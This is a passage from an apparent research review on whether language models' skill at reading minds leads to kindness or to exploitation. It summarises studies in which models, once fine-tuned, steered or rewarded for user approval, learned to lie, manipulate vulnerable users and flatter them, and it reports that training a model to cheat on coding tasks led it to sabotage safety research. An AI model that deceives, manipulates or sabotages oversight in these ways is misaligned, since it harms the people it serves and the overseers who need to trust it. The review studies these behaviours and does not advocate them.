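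This again suggests that calculating payoffs, more than modelling other players, reduced cooperation. But a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice. Some explanations for cooperating were also partly selfish. Llama's explanation for contributing everything was partly that this would increase its own payoff, although each token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor if all seven players were in the same group (1.6/7). Contributing could increase its payoff only if it led others to contribute more, give rewards or withhold punishments.

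### Newer models and what they know about the other player

Later models adapt to how their partners behave, rather than simply becoming more selfish as they improve. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. On average, they cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with partners who tried to exploit them. Matching a partner's behaviour also makes sense for a selfish player if the game continues.

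In the last round, when cooperation could no longer earn any future benefit, Gemini 3 still always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation. It cooperated more with bad-reputation partners if they had shown cooperative emotions. This behavior is harder to explain as a calculation about points, but Gemini could be following a learned rule about whom to treat well, without working out what the partner thinks.

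Models seem to differ less in strategic skill than in willingness to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found similar competence across frontier models but cooperation rates that varied 48-fold. Four Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. The clustering by company suggests that training choices matter a great deal, but the companies' models differ in too many ways to show which choices matter. The study also measured competence in competitive games, which is not the same as mentalizing.

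Some models withhold help even when they lose nothing by giving it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), 39% of the private reasoning passages written by OpenAI's o3 contained clear arguments for not cooperating, compared with none of those written by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Always helping was the best strategy, so correct payoff calculations can't explain this. Some of the models treated the task as a negotiation and tried to trade information they could have given away. GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned this way but still did badly because it wasn't competent enough at the task, so poor results alone don't show an unwillingness to help.

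A model's apparent generosity can also depend on small details. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports no cooperation among OpenAI models, including o1-preview, in a public goods game with punishment, but perfect coordination once the models could exchange messages. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models without explicit reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time in two games, regardless of how many past rounds it could see. In another game, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate rose from under 1% to 99% when it could see three past rounds instead of two, then fell to zero with five. That pattern doesn't look like stable concern for others or stable selfishness.

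*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling some models how similar the other player was to them could increase cooperation. A selfish player can have a reason to cooperate with a near-copy, because the copy will probably make the same choice. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. They may have been responding to the hint that similarity mattered, without working out what the other player would do.

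A model can predict what someone will do without acting on that prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with the older GPT-4 in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. People often take turns. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked, but kept choosing its own preferred option. The researchers then devised a prompt that has the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Like the perspective-taking instructions in human experiments, this prompts the model to use an ability it already has.

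### Changing conduct without lessons about minds

If the use of mentalizing depends on motive, researchers should be able to make a model treat people worse without making it better at reading them. Several experiments have made models behave worse, but measuring how well the models read people has proved harder.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, could make them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The usual evaluation measures how often a fine-tuned model gives such answers. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), this measure can count a loss of capability as misalignment.

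Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on eight kinds of misconduct and tracked their capability, coherence and refusals. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. Tracking capability is an improvement, but a model can get better or worse at mentalizing while its general capability stays the same, so researchers need to test mentalizing separately.

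Emergent misalignment also may not resemble a change of character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance from the training data and harmfulness had an average correlation of −.73. They argue that the effect differs fundamentally from adopting an evil persona. If so, a harmful answer in one setting is weak evidence about how the model will treat people in another.

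Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, change character more directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, then subtract the model's average internal activity during the second set from its average during the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. This can change how a model behaves without teaching it anything about other people. Researchers would have to test the model's mentalizing with and without the vector to show that this ability stays the same.

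Two studies from 2026 measured something close to mentalizing before and after changing how models behaved. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, to answer personality questionnaires as an extreme Machiavellian, narcissist or psychopath would. The smallest training set had 36 items. They then gave the models an empathy questionnaire and six scenarios in which the model had information that another player needed. In three, lying would earn the model more at the other player's expense. In the other three, telling the truth would help the other player with little or no loss to the model.

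| Fine-tuned to resemble | Self-rated cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | Selfish lies (out of 3) | Helpful truths (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one (original models) | 3.62 | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| A Machiavellian | 3.63 | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| A narcissist | 4.16 | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| A psychopath | 3.84 | 1.53 | 2.02 |

The fine-tuned models lied more and helped less, while their self-rated cognitive empathy stayed the same or rose. Self-ratings are very weak evidence of ability even in people, and these models had just learned to answer questionnaires in character. The "narcissist" models may have rated themselves higher simply because narcissists claim to understand others well. The study shows that training can make models more deceptive without teaching them about minds, but it doesn't show whether their mentalizing changed.

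In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features researchers can label. They amplified three features linked to manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. The model then chose darker responses to short workplace and social scenarios, and its average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its self-rated cognitive empathy fell slightly, from 3.92 to 3.50.

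In Berg and Lulla's scenarios, the model's answers changed by about three quarters of a point. The reported effect size of 10.62 would be extremely large in a study of people, but it is this high because the model's answers varied so little between five runs.

Berg and Lulla also conclude that the change left deception completely unaffected. This is doubtful because the steered model became more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. They didn't count either as deception, but many people would.

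The separate lying task may also not have been sensitive enough to detect an increase in deception. In another condition, Berg and Lulla just told the model to act as a Machiavellian, and it averaged 4.83 across the 12 scenarios. If its scores on the two deception scenarios had stayed at 1, the average couldn't have exceeded 4.33, even with a 5 on each of the other ten ((10 × 5 + 2 × 1)/12). The prompt must have increased deception in those scenarios, but the model's answers on the lying task didn't change. Because the lying task didn't detect that increase, it can't rule out that steering increased deception too.

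### Rewarding a model for pleasing users

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for using what it learns about people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the rest.

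The models had to distinguish between users based on what they wrote, which is at least a crude form of reading people. Training then rewarded the models for exploiting the difference. This roughly fits the idea that social skill serves whatever goal a system has, but the experiment doesn't show that the models represented what users believed or felt. They may have learned only that certain phrases go with easy approval. The users were also simulated, and real people may give fewer or less consistent signs of vulnerability.

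Later work has used reinforcement learning for both harmful and helpful ends. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained models to influence how another model learns. The same training method led them to exploit the other model in some games, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and to steer it towards mutually beneficial outcomes in games where both players could gain from coordinating. But the method needs no explicit model of the other player's mind, so this is better evidence about influence than about mentalizing. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make models less deceptive over a whole conversation.

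### Persuading people without reading them

A model could persuade people by working out what each person believes and fears, or by giving everyone many good arguments. Evidence on whether tailoring helps is mixed. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that personalization had only small effects and that packing replies with facts mattered much more. Sandra Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

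Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human experts. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters moved them 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54.

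The researchers then coached the debaters for about eight hours and made some of the AI persuaders write at human length and speed. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), so length and speed seem to account for the whole lead.

The unrestricted AI moved people by about 13.8 points, compared with 9.7 for the coached debaters. Restricting the AI reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. The remaining 70% could come from good arguments, from adapting to the person, or both, and this comparison can't separate them. It also can't show whether the models are inclined to manipulate, because the researchers instructed them to persuade.

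Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game in which persuaders had to find out what their target knew and wanted. The target chose among three policies and was missing four of nine facts about them. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's favourite, but learning all four would lead to a different choice. A good persuader therefore had to ask questions and then reveal facts selectively.

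The first target was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts and answered questions honestly but never volunteered information. When persuaders could see what the target knew and wanted, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and humans 22%. When they had to find this out themselves, o3 succeeded 6% of the time and humans 29%.

Suppose a persuader reveals six facts at random, possibly repeating some, and succeeds only by revealing both useful facts and neither of the other two missing ones. The chance of success is

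(7/9)⁶ − 2(6/9)⁶ + (5/9)⁶ ≈ 7.5%.

This matches the chance rate Moore and colleagues got by simulating a random persuader. When o3 had to find out what the target knew and wanted, it revealed 5.3 facts on average and did about as well as the random persuader. Humans asked more questions and revealed 2.5 facts on average.

The result changed when people played the target, following assigned preferences. Without being shown what the targets knew and wanted, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders. That difference was not significant, but o3 no longer did worse. In a third experiment, about people's real beliefs, o3 again outperformed human persuaders, and the difference was significant when o3 had information about the targets' views.

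Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can work without the kind of mentalizing their first experiment tests. People may volunteer information or respond to rhetoric, which the program in that experiment did not do. This resembles the explanation that human manipulators succeed by using flattery and other tactics that work on almost anyone.

The experiments don't show that o3 can't mentalize. It may have failed with the program because it planned badly over several steps or because the program was an unusually unhelpful partner. In the role-playing experiment, the researchers also excluded 182 of 413 trials because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned preferences. o3 is a 2025 model, so later models may ask better questions.

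### Training mentalizing itself

None of these experiments closely matches teaching three-year-olds about false beliefs and then watching whether they lie. Searches of the preprint literature found no study that trains a model to reason about others' mental states and then measures both helping and deceiving.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach language models mentalizing and found that they improved on new and harder tests, provided the training questions couldn't be answered by superficial tricks. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports less encouraging results for small models. Both papers measured performance on mentalizing tests, so they don't show how a model would use the skill.

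Other studies partly address how social reasoning affects models' treatment of others. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) studies whether models coordinate better when they reason about each other to the same depth, but partners who share a goal have little reason to deceive. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) looks at ultimatum games, where generous offers may be strategic. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) tested models for deception after fine-tuning them to represent themselves and others more similarly, which is different from making them more accurate about what others think.

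*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies that GPT-3 failed at even in simple scenarios. As with young children, the ability to deceive may depend on representing false beliefs. But the comparison is confounded because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3 in size, data and training, and being able to deceive when a task calls for it doesn't show that a model would deceive otherwise.

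In a direct test, researchers would train half the copies of one model on stories about beliefs and half on stories about physical events, as in the experiments with children. Within each half, they would fine-tune some copies to benefit others and some to maximize their own points, then give every copy chances to help and to deceive. The selfish copies would be the most informative, because the stories about beliefs should make them deceive less if reasoning about minds produces care, and deceive more skillfully if it serves the goals they already have.

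## Whether the human findings carry over to trained AI systems

Until someone runs such a direct test on language models, predictions about socially skilled AI will rely heavily on research about humans. But *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that even if an AI system fits a model of how people make moral choices, other findings about people don't automatically apply to that system.

### From many people to one machine

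Most of the human evidence is correlations across people, which don't show what happens when one person changes. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practised more, but a typist who speeds up will make more mistakes.

Suppose a person's kindness is *K* = *a* + *bM*, where *M* is mentalizing and *a* is everything else that makes the person kind. If *K* and *M* both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation across people is

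*r* = *b* + cov(*a*, *M*).

The correlation of .19 in children could mean that *b* is .19 and nothing else contributes, that *b* is zero and good mindreaders are kinder for other reasons, or that *b* is −.10 and those other reasons contribute .29. A developer who improves a model's mentalizing and changes nothing else needs to know *b*, which can't be determined from the correlation alone.

The range of skill in the human studies may also be too narrow. If scores are normally distributed, only about one child in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above average, so the 6,432 children behind that correlation probably included none. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that large language models consistently beat people, including psychology students, on tests of cognitive empathy. If later models read people far better than any human can, the human data won't cover that part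 of the range. The relation could easily change there, because the insight that helps someone notice that a friend is upset might, at a much higher level, let a liar avoid ever getting caught.

### What produces the links in people

Whether a link carries over depends on what causes it. Parents who talk a lot about feelings may teach their children to understand other people and to treat them well. For language models, a shared cause could be the developer's money, since a richer company can build a more perceptive model and also spend more on training it to behave. Mentalizing and good conduct might then correlate across models too. If shared causes explain the whole human correlation, *b* is zero, and improving a model's mentalizing alone won't change how it treats anyone.

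People may also be kinder when they read others well because they find another person's distress unpleasant, and they have to notice it first. Kindness would then depend on mentalizing and affective empathy (*E*) together:

*K* = *a* + *cM* + *dME*.

Each extra unit of mentalizing adds *c* + *dE*. Without affective empathy only *c* is left, and it may be zero.

Language models may have nothing that corresponds to *E*. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companions as having no felt emotions and no self that persists between prompts. *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* (Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney, 2024) points out that models learn to attribute mental states from patterns in text, whereas people typically do it by empathizing. A model could therefore get better at reading people without becoming more responsive to their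 distress. But developers can train a model to help whenever it detects distress, and that trained response would serve as *E* in the equation whether or not the model feels anything.

Reputation gives even selfish people a reason to be kind. Someone who can tell what will anger a colleague can avoid doing it, which matters if they have to work together for years. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, except for any stored notes the developer's system gives it. A user who feels cheated can't penalize the model unless the developer collects complaints and retrains it. Without this pressure, the part of the human link between mind-reading skill and kindness that comes from fear of consequences should disappear.

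During training, however, people's ratings work somewhat like a reputation. Fabes and colleagues describe research by Sharma and others on five AI assistants, all of which tended to tell users what the users already seemed to believe. The human raters, and the programs trained to imitate them, sometimes preferred a convincing answer that confirmed the user's beliefs to an accurate one. With such rewards, a model that reads people better will learn to please them, which can mean flattering them.

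Impulsivity might explain some of the small mentalizing deficit that goes with psychopathic traits, since impulsive people may rush through tests and also hurt others on the spur of the moment. A model doesn't get bored or lose its temper, so the deficit could shrink to nothing, and a callous model might read people as well as any other. A weak model may still fail at both reading people and helping them, because it is bad at most things. Written reasoning, the nearest thing a model has to stopping to think, may even make a model less kind. It has gone with more robust performance on mentalizing tests, but also with less cooperation, sometimes far less, in the models that Li and Shirado compared.

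### Does understanding bring concern?

Some philosophers think understanding other people properly is enough to make someone care about them. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that recognizing other people as equally real gives a person a reason to help them, even without a separate desire to help. If that is right, a machine that fully understood what pain is like for someone would have a reason to prevent it.

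The three-year-olds who learned about beliefs and started to lie are evidence against a simple version of this view. Nagel's defenders could reply that predicting where someone will look for a sweet is much less than recognizing that person as real. But if we say that every callous mindreader hasn't truly understood, we can't use a test score to determine whether a machine has the kind of understanding that matters.

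In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the opposite view, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. A brilliant system could therefore aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for complicated goals.

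Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, a system could believe that a lie will hurt someone and not be moved by that belief. But Bostrom says his thesis would hold even if Hume were wrong. A strong enough desire might override any motivation that a system's beliefs produce, or a system might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

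These arguments make it hard to treat mindreading as a safeguard. Reading people is useful for almost any goal that people can help or hinder, so we can infer little about a system's goals from its skill at reading people.

Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations are possible, though, not how common they are. Skill and kindness could still be strongly correlated, positively or negatively, among the AI systems that companies build. To predict the correlation, we need to know how companies train those systems.

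### The psychopath analogy

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it concentrates on understanding and displaying feelings and overlooks having them. Lulla and colleagues apply the argument to language models, warning that a system that can predict when people are most vulnerable, but doesn't share their feelings, may use the prediction to manipulate them. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) adds that psychopaths simulate empathy to win a victim's trust and then exploit it without regret, and predicts that AI systems will one day be able to do the same.

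People with strong psychopathic traits do slightly worse than others on mentalizing tasks, unlike the psychopath in this argument, who reads people very well. Lulla and colleagues describe cognitive empathy as intact in people with dark traits, based on self-ratings from 277 adults. In their analysis, these ratings didn't help to predict psychopathy or Machiavellianism. They did help to predict narcissism, but when tested on new participants, that statistical model was slightly less accurate than guessing the average for everyone (*R*² = −.09).

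A machine could be more worrying than a psychopath, because a psychopath's mediocre insight limits the damage he can do and a machine might not have that limit. But few if any human psychopaths combine excellent mindreading with a complete lack of feeling, so studying them can't show us how a machine that did would behave.

The analogy also assumes that AI systems have a psychopath's motives. Nerantzi (2025), in *'All AIs are psychopaths'?*, notes that AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions and can reason about how to reach a goal. But psychopaths also tend to be impulsive and to enjoy being in charge. Low empathy alone predicts aggression only weakly in adults, and a machine without empathy, such as a pocket calculator, can be harmless. If Fabes and colleagues are right that nothing persists on the machine's side between prompts, we also can't assume that a model has selfish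 interests to pursue. The danger would have to come from the goals its training or its users give it.

It is also hard to establish how much affective empathy a model has. *Heartificial Intelligence* found that models scored significantly lower on it than people. But in tests by Lulla and colleagues, models' self-ratings before fine-tuning were higher on the two affective scales (4.53 and 4.64 out of 5) than on cognitive empathy (3.62). After fine-tuning on a Machiavellian's questionnaire answers, the score for not enjoying other people's pain fell from 4.64 to 2.39. These tests measure only the answers a model produces, and developers can train it to claim feelings or deny them.

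People's impressions of a model don't settle the matter either. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports that people rated a language model highly for intelligence and rationality but not for compassion, and takes this as support for comparing such models to psychopaths. The ratings reflect how the model's writing came across, which may have little to do with how it would treat someone.

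The neurologist Antonio Damasio, one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, proposes giving machines something to lose. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that a system would monitor variables representing its own health and try to keep them in balance, which bad actions would upset and good ones would restore. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) also favours building in affective empathy, modelled on how people are thought to simulate one another's feelings, but calls current attempts rudimentary.

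Vulnerability alone would give a machine a reason to protect itself but not other people. Damasio's system would protect others only if its designers made harm to them register as harm to itself. Its concern for others would then come from that link, and designers might be able to train such concern directly, without a fear of damage that could make the machine resist being switched off. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes critics who think emotion could make AI less rational and who worry that machines that imitate moral feeling could covertly influence people's values.

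### Traits learned from human writing

A language model may acquire human associations between traits without human biology, because it learns from human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each example in the later training is evidence about what sort of character would give the answer it contains. This could explain why, as Anthropic's *persona selection model* article reports, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research.

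Suppose the Assistant could be either a kind character or a manipulative one. If training worked like ideal reasoning from evidence, each answer would change the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(answer | kind) / P(answer | manipulative).

A nurse and a con artist might be equally likely to work out that a patient has misunderstood a bill. Training on that answer would then improve mentalizing without changing the odds that the Assistant is kind rather than manipulative. But suppose those odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of kindness, and a manipulator is 10% more likely than a kind character to give each training answer. After 50 independent examples, the odds of kindness would fall by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, leaving a 7% chance that the Assistant is kind. Real training isn't this tidy, and similar examples aren't independent evidence, but small hints about character could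 matter a lot. Training on stories about swindlers might therefore teach the same skill as training on stories about nurses but give the Assistant a different character.

A model trained on human writing learns patterns in the text, which may differ from those in life. Fiction is full of manipulators with brilliant insight into their victims, but researchers have mostly found that manipulative people read others about as well as average or slightly worse. A model could reproduce the stereotype and show a link between manipulation and skill at reading minds that researchers mostly haven't found in people.

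Some evidence suggests that models learn how traits go together. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built a separate representation of each trait in a small Qwen model and found that these were organized much as the traits are in millions of human ratings. Those ratings reflect how people judge one another, so they may include shared stereotypes. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) compared the correlations between traits in three models with those in people. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the human pattern at .43, compared with .56 between groups of people, while Llama-3.1-8B didn't reproduce the pattern.

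Lulla and colleagues' models also acquired traits that tend to occur together in people. Fine-tuning on Machiavellian answers raised psychopathy scores from 2.16 to 3.86 out of 5, on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training set. Questionnaires for the two traits cover similar attitudes, which makes the increase less surprising.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested the idea more directly. They trained three models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and caring about the user, and measured how the other 23 changed. They then checked how well various predictions matched these side effects. The table gives rank correlations, which compare the order of the predicted and observed effects.

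| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the observed side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | .71 |
| Average side effects of training other traits | .58 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | .58 |
| Fine-tuning meant to train no trait in particular | .34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | .32 |
| The models' own forecasts | .24 |

Predictions based on human psychology did better than chance, but no better than a prediction that ignored which trait the researchers were training. The comparison is rough because the rows don't all use the same runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the human correlations from its knowledge of the literature. Still, predictions that a model's traits will move together as a person's do are likely to be wrong often.

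Cooperation was one of the clearest cases where the human pattern didn't carry over. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but fine-tuning models to cooperate made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Perhaps the models learned to go along with whatever someone asks. Hunter and colleagues didn't include mentalizing among the traits they studied, so we don't know what effect training it would have. Mentalizing is a skill, and training a skill may have different effects from training a disposition.

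### Why training studies are a closer guide

Experiments that teach people to read minds come closer to what a developer does, because they change *M* and then measure behaviour. Random assignment keeps *a* the same on average in the trained and untrained groups.

But a few lessons about beliefs probably don't change most of a child's other motives, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the same network that produces the rest of a model's behaviour, so it can change *a* as well as *M*. Even when Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on examples meant to teach no particular trait, the model's score for caring about the user fell by 0.34 on their standardized scale. In runs that targeted other traits, it fell by 0.99 on average. In general, the model became more like the version that existed before its developer trained it to be an assistant.

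A model that became less caring after lessons about beliefs might therefore have changed because of the fine-tuning itself rather than the content of the lessons. Comparing it with a copy trained on stories about physical events would help distinguish the two, as in the lying experiment with three-year-olds. Even then, the result might depend on the training method. Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of fine-tuning on examples correlated at only .42 with those of reinforcement learning aimed at the same traits.

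Reinforcement learning also differs from the children's lessons. Their trainer taught them what other people would think, and the chance to win sweets was separate from the lessons. A developer who rewards a model for closing sales simultaneously trains it to read customers and to exploit what it learns about them.

The finding that better mentalizing makes deception easier is the human result most likely to carry over to AI, because it depends least on human nature. A child or a machine needs some way to predict what a person will believe in order to mislead them reliably, so the result should hold for any system that has a reason to deceive. How often a trained model has such a reason depends on what its developers reward and what its users ask for, and we can't learn that from experiments with children.
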